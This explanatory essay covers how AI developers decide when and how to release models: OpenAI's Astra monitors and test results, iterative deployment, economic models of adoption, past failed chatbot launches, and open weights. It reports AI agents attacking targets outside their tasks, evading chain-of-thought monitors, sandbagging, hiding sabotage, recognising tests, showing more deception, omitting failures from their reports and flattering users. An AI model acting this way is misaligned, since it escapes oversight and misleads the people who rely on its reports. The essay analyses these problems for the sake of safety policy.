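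On August 18 OpenAI described a new monitoring system in which small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The system was more expensive than OpenAI would have needed just to look careful. The company estimated that it added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

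On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the evidence. In one assessment led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that merely opening a web page let it run commands on the computer. In another, it gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. In a test on recently disclosed flaws, it also used two previously unknown ones.

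OpenAI identified two routes to serious harm, an attacker using Astra and Astra acting without authorisation, and both contributed to the delay. To reduce misuse, the company trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and set stricter limits for accounts that seemed risky. To reduce unauthorised behaviour, it changed the model's training and extended a version of its internal monitoring to customers. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before continuing. If a customer's software is using the model directly, the task simply stops.

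OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. Astra still had its hacking ability, but OpenAI had put more safeguards around it and given the strongest version to fewer people. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. This public version could check code for flaws and repair them, but it would refuse to write programs that exploited them. OpenAI planned to relax that limit for approved defenders through a separate access programme.

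The limits also hindered honest users. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A defender who must wait for approval may take longer to fix a flaw. So even a developer that cares only about preventing harm has to weigh these delays against the attacks its safeguards prevent.

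### How much the Astra tests show

OpenAI published two striking comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. One concerns misuse and the other the model's own behaviour.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful cybersecurity requests | 59% refused | 91.5% refused | Prompts designed to get round the model's refusals |
| Attacking targets outside the assigned task | 56% of tests | 0% of tests | Simulated environment with very hard or impossible tasks, without production safeguards |

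The refusal test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training to refuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company builds a fixed set of these prompts using other AI models, which are instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. It then tests a model on them without the additional filters that protect it in normal use. If the published percentages come from this set, as seems likely, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because the prompts were written to defeat models like it. OpenAI notes that it expects older models to score lower for this reason.

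Astra could also have done well by learning to recognise the style of the attacks used in training. To check for this, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training. OpenAI reports high refusal rates across these tests, which suggests that Astra learned something more general.

Is 91.5% enough? Attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had the same 8.5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

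1 − 0.915ⁿ

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once against Astra passes 50% on the eighth attempt. Against Sol, where each attempt has a 41% chance of success, it reaches 65% on the second. Astra's training would therefore slow a persistent attacker but not stop one.

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. An attacker learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt, but repeated suspicious requests also give the developer more chances to notice the account and restrict it. This is why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone, and why the percentage does not show what share of real attacks would succeed. OpenAI also ran a separate test in which attackers adapted over several messages, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

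The second comparison came from a honeypot, a tempting target that testers set up to see whether someone will attack it. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. Each model had to exploit a particular piece of software, and OpenAI tested whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI set its safeguards to monitor without blocking anything, to see what the models would do if nothing stopped them.

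Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The launch announcement two days later gives Sol's figure as 48%, with Astra still at zero. The difference between the models is large in either case, but neither figure measures how often Sol oversteps in ordinary use, because few office workers give an agent an impossible hacking task and turn off its safeguards.

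If a model makes no forbidden attempts in 100 independent tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 tests about one time in 20. With no attempts in 1,000 tests, the limit falls to about 0.3%. At that rate, the model would still make about 3,000 forbidden attempts if customers gave it a million comparable tasks.

A larger sample would not help if Astra could recognise tests, because it might leave a honeypot alone and still attack a real target. On September 9 OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the honeypot related to Astra's training. The company added that observing no failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the result alongside evidence that the model sometimes recognised tests.

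Other results also show an improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These tasks were closer to ordinary work than the honeypot was. The improvement was also smaller, which is a reason to regard the honeypot's fall from 56% to zero as the most favourable of the available measurements.

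OpenAI had meanwhile become less able to observe the model. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes concealed sabotage. Because Astra was following instructions, these results show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI still released the model, which seemed less likely to misbehave but was better able to hide misbehavior.

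### GPT-6.1 held back, GPT-6.2 released

On September 28, less than four weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, news came that OpenAI would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

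OpenAI had planned to release its next Astra model in October but held it back over concerns about its behaviour. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Reuters, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, added that the model had shown more deception, and that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, had said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

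Restricted access would not have solved this problem. A company can reduce misuse by choosing trustworthy customers, but an agent that exceeds its instructions may do so for an honest customer as readily as for a criminal. If the agent also gives a false report, the customer does not know that anything needs correcting. The developer can further limit what the model can reach or retrain it, but until one of these works, the developer has good reason to withhold the model from everyone.

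OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical capability level, so high capability alone was not enough to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model failed because of how it used its abilities. A developer that tested only for dangerous capabilities could have missed this problem, so OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed making such checks earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour.

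OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, quotes and summarises the card's main findings in a critical review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model again met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, and it was the first model OpenAI had released that reached High for AI self-improvement.

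On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, so the change from GPT-6.1 was a return to a standard OpenAI had already accepted rather than a clear advance. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, so a user who reads that a task is finished may not learn that part of it failed.

Tests also showed that the new model was in some ways easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI tried to limit misuse by making it refuse a different range of high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considered this a partial remedy. OpenAI described the model's safeguards as its strongest yet and strengthened its protections against outsiders copying the model through distillation. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the system card, OpenAI set out its controls for each stage from research to release and acknowledged that stricter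 requirements were slowing its releases.

Mowshowitz doubted that this was enough. The new model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. If a model has become better at recognising tests, the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was two months earlier. Mowshowitz added that the challenges were growing, so similar scores meant that OpenAI was falling behind. He still thought that monitors that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

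This objection applies to any policy of waiting until safeguards match abilities, because the developer needs some way to tell when they do. With GPT-2, OpenAI could look for misuse on public forums and hope that what it saw was typical. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it had far more thorough tests, but the model could sometimes detect that it was being tested. OpenAI could answer that it did not depend on any one test and that monitoring would continue after release. That answer depends on how well the monitoring works, and it was becoming easier for OpenAI's models to evade.

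## Releasing early in order to learn control

Some developers favour iterative deployment, which means releasing successive versions of a model early so that real use shows what needs correcting. They argue that if no test before release can show how a model will behave among its users, a firm that waits for such a test may wait forever. On this view, a firm learns to control a technology by releasing it, starting with versions too weak to do much damage.

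### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI adopted this policy after changing its mind about how AI would progress. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to systems that changed the world. Nobody could have practised for that jump on a similar system, so it seemed sensible to treat weak systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expects steady progress, in which people can learn useful lessons about each new system from the similar one before it. If so, it argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Early release also gives society time to adapt.

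The argument depends on steady progress. If a new model can do something its predecessors could not do at all, developers may have learned little about the danger from years of watching those earlier models. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the policy in November 2026, after the company's agents had broken into outside systems. He called the break-ins part of a learning process and said the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe was to confront reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a New York Times story. A month earlier, he had argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them, according to Revell's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (2026). Only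 the November argument is about control, because the earlier one could justify a release from which the company learned nothing.

Even a large test can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

Using a model can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built to work alone for long periods and got round restrictions in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

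The users in that case were OpenAI's own staff, so the company learned from use without releasing the model to the public. Someone who favours holding models back could accept everything OpenAI did. But staff trials also carry risks, and OpenAI warned a few weeks later that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.

### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

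OpenAI has also found a way to learn, before releasing a model, some of what it would otherwise learn only afterwards. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI compares its predictions with what the new model does.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested simulated deployment on about 1.3 million conversations. The method correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were correct in 7. The method also made it harder for models to recognise a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by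 simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones.

The forecasts were still far from reliable. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model gave a better estimate for 9 of the 20 types of misbehaviour. The largest error was for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to an imperfect imitation of the model's tools, which engineers may be able to improve. Rare failures are a harder problem to fix, since OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

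The method needs conversations with earlier models, so OpenAI's past releases make its next one more predictable. But a company with no users of its own could use public conversations instead. The researchers' estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average when they used WildChat, a public collection, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. A firm that holds back therefore gives up less knowledge about common failures than the case for early release implies.

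### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify changing it. By the time people know the consequences, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and argue that many who cite it neglect his remedies.

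His main remedy was to prefer technologies that stay correctable. He thought people should choose options whose mistakes they can find quickly and fix cheaply, keep alternatives so that they do not depend on a single technology, and avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. If they do not know what a correction would cost, they should prefer the option with low fixed costs, because they will lose less if they abandon it. They should also keep looking for mistakes long after the technology is established.

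Developers can cite Collingridge to defend releasing early, because they proceed in small steps and learn from each, or to defend holding back, because customers come to depend on a product and resist changes to it. The two sides disagree about whether a release is a small, reversible step.

A developer can change a hosted chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, but the data centres behind the leading models show several of Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology: heavy capital spending, long lead times and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He also thought that competition made a technology harder to correct, because rivals race to improve the same technology instead of exploring alternatives.

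Collingridge also cared about who corrects a technology. Genus and Stirling emphasise that he wanted to give more influence to people who are usually left out of decisions about technology. When a company releases a model, watches its users and decides alone what counts as a mistake, only that company can correct the technology.

### Two economic models

Two economic models give different answers about when early adoption of AI is worth the risk, largely because their assumptions about how people discover harm differ. Both describe a planner deciding how widely a society should adopt AI, rather than a firm deciding when to release it.

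In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that society learns whether AI is harmful by using it. The model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if it is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. At the start, the planner thinks there is a probability μ that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it. Society therefore learns for certain whether AI is harmful if everyone adopts it, and learns nothing if no one does.

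If the planner can reverse the decision, the expected value of full adoption, ignoring any discount for the future, is

(b − μd) + (1 − μ)b

The second term is positive because the planner will keep AI only if it has proved harmless. With invented values of 1 for b, 3 for d and 45% for μ, society on average loses 0.35 in the first period and gains 0.55 in the second, a net gain of 0.20. So adopting AI can make sense even when society expects to lose at first, because the knowledge gained can be worth more than the expected loss.

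If the planner cannot reverse the decision, any harm continues into the second period, and the expected value of full adoption falls to −0.70. Partial adoption also has a negative expected value, so the planner should not adopt AI. If the chance of harm is 35%, however, the best choice is for about 46% of society to adopt AI in the first period, even though those adopters can never give it up.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that may cause a disaster at some unknown date, after which some industries that use it will be unable to switch back. They assume that evidence about this risk arrives at the same rate however many industries have adopted the technology. A planner who waits therefore learns just as fast as one who adopts, and risks less.

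As the years pass without a disaster, the planner's estimate μ of the chance that one will ever come falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one. In their main example, μ starts at 20% and the average wait for a disaster is 20 years. The estimate is still about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Adoption should accordingly be slow. It takes about 40 years to reach every industry if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

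In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and the damage may be permanent. When potential damage is large, faster improvement gives the planner more reason to make sure before committing.

Gans asks how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period under each of the two assumptions. In the table, a planner is optimistic if they would adopt AI even without learning anything more, and pessimistic otherwise.

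| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Through use** | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic; possibly faster if pessimistic |
| **With time alone** | No change | Slower if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

Neither assumption holds for every harm. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and learning this from public use would be dangerous. It is much less likely to discover how millions of lonely people will come to treat a chatbot. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their assumption partly for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few industries.

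In both models, a period without incidents counts as evidence of safety. That evidence is weaker for misuse because, as Ovadya and Whittlestone point out, a capability that nobody has misused yet may still be close to being misused.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends experimenting on a small scale while people can still limit the consequences, rather than pausing. That would reduce the damage from mistakes, but in Gans's model an experiment covering 1% of society has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. Small experiments work best for failures that even a small group of users would soon encounter.

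A firm also has different incentives from a planner. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a dangerous technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, even if they reason correctly about the risks. A firm may therefore be right that release will teach it something and still release too soon, because other people bear much of the damage.

### Five releases that went wrong

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay about 16 hours after releasing it in March 2016. Users had found they could make Tay repeat whatever they typed, and it also produced offensive posts of its own. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, wrote afterwards that the company had tested Tay with varied groups of users but had overlooked this kind of attack. A few testers told to make Tay say something vile would probably have found the weakness in an hour. Microsoft learned to expect hostile users, and its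 next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided subjects such as politics.

Galactica, a language model that Meta designed to help scientists, had one main fault: it wrote convincing but false articles and invented references. Meta already knew about this when it released a demo in November 2022, and the website warned that language models could make things up. In the three days the demo was online, Meta learned how angrily scientists would react to a tool that did this in the style of a research paper. It could have learned the same thing from a small trial among scientists.

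The chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023 is a better argument for early release. Microsoft first opened it to a limited number of people. In long conversations, the chatbot insulted some of them and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, then relaxed the limit over the following months. The company said that very long conversations could confuse the model and that it had not fully expected people to use the chatbot for entertainment.

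But Microsoft could have learned this sooner by having testers hold long conversations. A user of an earlier trial had also complained about the chatbot's rudeness on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022. A company learns little from releasing a product early if nobody acts on what users report.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a more awkward case for the policy because feedback from users helped cause the failure. The update made the model flatter people and endorse foolish or dangerous plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, so this signal rewarded flattery, and it seems to have weakened other signals that kept flattery in check.

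OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such problems. A test would have been easy to build, since researchers had been measuring flattery for years.

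In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to publish those instructions and monitor Grok around the clock. In July, after another change to the instructions, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the faulty instructions were active for 16 hours. The company had learned in May how much damage a few lines of instructions could do, but its new precautions did not prevent a second failure. Testing each change on a sample of recent posts would probably have exposed both faults.

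A worse failure followed around the start of 2026, when users got Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on January 9 and announced broader blocks on such edits on January 14, more than two weeks after the trend began. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The danger could have been recognised without releasing the tool to millions of users, because apps that undress people in photographs were already notorious, and in August 2025 a journalist had obtained topless videos of Taylor Swift from Grok's video generator.

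In all five cases, modest testing could probably have found the fault, or had already found it. These famous failures are therefore poor evidence that developers had to release their products to learn. However, they do not refute OpenAI's claim that tests miss rare failures, because journalists are more likely to notice common and spectacular ones.

### Which harms a developer can correct

Even when a developer can correct a hosted model, the harm done before the fix depends on how fast the model causes it and how long the developer takes to notice and act. Bing's rude replies reached a limited group, and a cap on questions stopped most of them. Grok's image editing did far more damage because it worked quickly and at scale, and affected people who had never chosen to use it.

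| Release | What the developer corrected | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Tay** | It took the chatbot offline and deleted posts | Screenshots of the posts |
| **Galactica** | It removed the public demo | Copies of the weights that people had downloaded |
| **Bing** | It shortened conversations | The distress of some early users |
| **GPT-4o** | It restored an earlier version | Decisions people had made on the model's advice |
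| **Grok** | It changed the instructions and restricted image edits | Images that other people had saved or shared |

Correcting a model does not undo some harms, such as a death or criminals learning a method of attack. Other harms grow unnoticed. For example, a chatbot may gradually make its users more dependent on it without giving any single answer worth reporting, so the developer may find out only when the dependence is widespread.

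People can also become attached to a flawed product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI was technically able to withdraw the model, but its customers had made withdrawal difficult, as Collingridge would have predicted.

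Early release is easiest to defend when failures are visible, individually minor and quick to stop, and hardest when one failure could be catastrophic or the developer cannot take the technology back, as with open weights. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and suggests limiting them to trusted users or releasing tools the models have developed instead of the models themselves.

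## Giving control to users instead of the developer

Firms that hold a model back and firms that release one early usually both assume that the developer should stay in charge of it. Some developers and researchers reject this assumption. They favour open weights, which let people run a model on their own computers, and argue that a few companies should not decide what everyone else may do with such a general technology.

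### What users gain from open weights

A customer of a hosted model depends on its developer's decisions. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the users who had campaigned to keep it could not save a copy. If the weights had been open, they could have run the model for as long as they had suitable hardware.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces several benefits to this independence. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and train it further on patient records without sending the records to anyone. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, which they cannot do if a company has retired it. They can also study behaviour that a company's safeguards would block, such as online abuse.

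Openness also changes who decides what a model should refuse. The developer of a closed model decides this alone, even though its users disagree about it. In Meta's August 2026 letter *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gives the example of an unnamed leading model that refused to help write a message to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. A school with its own model could have trained it to write the message.

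The benefits have limits. Kapoor and colleagues point out that weights do not reveal the training data, so an outsider who finds a bias may be unable to trace its source. Developers of open models also see less of how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve. Most people will not run a large model themselves. They will use a company that hosts it, and that company can log their requests or close their accounts. Unlike customers of a closed model, though, they can take the same model to another host.

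### Safety through a balance of power

Zuckerberg also argues that wide distribution makes AI safer. In the Meta letter, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, an AI far better than any human lawyer. That person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superhuman hacking AI could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their own systems. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is a laboratory that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself, because nobody else could check it.

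The lawyer example depends on each side being able to answer the other before the judge decides, but an attacker gives no notice. A small clinic may have the same model as a criminal gang, but it has to find time to install software fixes, and the gang needs only one flaw that the clinic has missed. Biological defence is slower still, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software fix.

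Zuckerberg concedes that there is little precedent for judging the biological risk. He suggests controlling dangerous materials rather than knowledge, and changing the strategy if harmful examples emerge, but that change would come too late for open weights already released.

Zuckerberg himself proposes giving defenders a head start. He wants developers to share unfinished versions of new models with the government so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the maintainers of important software first for a similar reason, but Zuckerberg wants to avoid delaying public release.

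Wide access also does not require open weights. Meta plans to offer free AI agents to billions of people, and a free hosted service would spread the benefits while leaving Meta able to limit, correct and withdraw the model. The company would still give up some control, because Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people do, including any misuse.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the whole plan, calling it a path of "human replacement and disempowerment" (Fortune, 2026). He wants governments to pause advanced AI development and favour "controllable AI tools" instead. Giving every person a superintelligent agent does not put people in charge if nobody can control such an agent.

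### What the developer gives up

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor, correct or recall the copies people download. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, oppose open weights for the most capable models partly because the developer can no longer investigate abuse or slow down a suspicious user. Users can also remove a model's trained safeguards, so the developer's tests of the original model may reveal little about modified versions.

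Once users have their own copies of a model, the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) observes. A criminal who benefits from the flaw has good reason not to install the repair. But a bank that finds a fault in its copy can start work on a fix without waiting for the developer to agree that the fault matters.

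Some monitoring is still possible. Many people use open models through specialised hosting services, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with those services to detect abuse. This would not cover copies on private machines, where a careful criminal would run the model.

### OpenAI delays an open model

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model that it had planned to release the following week. Sam Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", because "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, made the same point: "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI could not rely on correcting the model after release, so it had to find more of the problems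 beforehand.

The delay lasted less than a month. On August 5, OpenAI released the model, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in two sizes. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret.

OpenAI published one of its safety tests on the same day. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a determined attacker might achieve. These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the High threshold in either area. In biology, they were at most slightly better than other open models.

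The result supported releasing the weights, but OpenAI could test only the methods its staff knew in 2025. People will still have the weights when someone finds better methods.

### Meta becomes more selective

Zuckerberg made his best-known case for openness in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied the release of Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model at the time. He wrote that organisations wanted to control their own models and avoid depending on a supplier that could change its terms. He also argued that giving models away cost Meta less than it would cost its closed rivals, because Meta, unlike them, did not make its money by selling access to models.

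Zuckerberg was more cautious a year later, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged catastrophic risk acceptable partly because of safeguards in the service around the model. Had Meta published the weights, people who downloaded them would not have received those safeguards. Apollo Research, an outside tester, also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found signs that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 tests, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or determined whether Meta launched the model. Even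 so, a developer should want better evidence than this before making a release it cannot reverse.

The August 2026 letter promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" and that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria. In September, Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" that some laboratories do not release the more advanced models they train. But The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* also quotes him as saying, "It’s not that everything we do is open source either."

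In October, Meta launched its strongest model, Muse Wonder, without publishing the weights, and days later published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons for withholding Muse Wonder's weights. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, yet Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes its use on a desktop computer, Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio. A model's size is therefore less of a barrier to users running it themselves than it used to be.

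Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people might run it without surrounding filters. It also attached a restrictive licence, which *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) criticises. Users must follow an acceptable use policy, and a company that earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement before it can offer the model in its products. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, which would leave Meta with some legal control over honest businesses but very little practical control over anyone else.

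### How much risk openness adds

Seger and colleagues accept that, by 2023, open-source development had brought large net benefits for most software and AI. They worry about later models that could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders, because many people can look for flaws and programmers can usually fix them. But a flaw in a model may take long and expensive research to understand, and may have no simple fix. They therefore conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to open, at least at first. They recommend staged release and supervised access for researchers, and accept that society's defences may later improve enough to make open release safe.

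Kapoor and colleagues ask how much an open model adds to the risk already posed by search engines, existing software and closed models. They call this increase the marginal risk. If a public encyclopedia already explains how a disease spreads, releasing a model that gives the same explanation adds little risk.

To estimate marginal risk, an analyst describes the attacker and the attack, then works out how much risk and what defences would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily the defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this procedure and found six incomplete.

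They also tried it on two dangers. They rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They rated the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people as considerable, because open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to depict a particular person and good defences were hard to find.

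Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with future models and Kapoor and colleagues with the evidence available in early 2024, so they disagree less than they appear to. They disagree most when a new model might be dangerous and nobody has evidence either way. Seger and colleagues would wait, because a release cannot be undone. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm, but some of that evidence may appear only after people have the weights. They acknowledge that their procedure cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, and that it does not weigh the risks of release against the benefits.

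Comparing each new model only with the models already available can also hide a large total increase in risk. If each release raises the existing risk by 5%, no single release looks alarming, but 15 releases more than double the risk (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). A developer can avoid this by also comparing each new model with what people could do at some fixed earlier date.

### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

People have since misused both open and closed models. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's cybersecurity emergency team, reported that malware called LameHug used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for stealing files. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. A competent programmer could have written the commands, so the open model probably added little risk. The malware also used a copy of the model hosted by Hugging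 Face, which could cut off access.

Some reports were false alarms. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's new open model, but researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype.

A more ambitious attack that year used a closed model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude reportedly did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the attack, but because the company hosted the model, it could detect the campaign, close the accounts and warn the victims. It could have done none of this if the group had been running a downloaded model.

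The low rating for flaw-finding looks less justified in 2026. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, but Mythos Preview and Astra can exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. Both are closed, but open models trail closed ones by only months, so defenders have limited time to prepare. Open models also help fix flaws. Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face used them to patch flaws during a recent security incident, apparently the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models.

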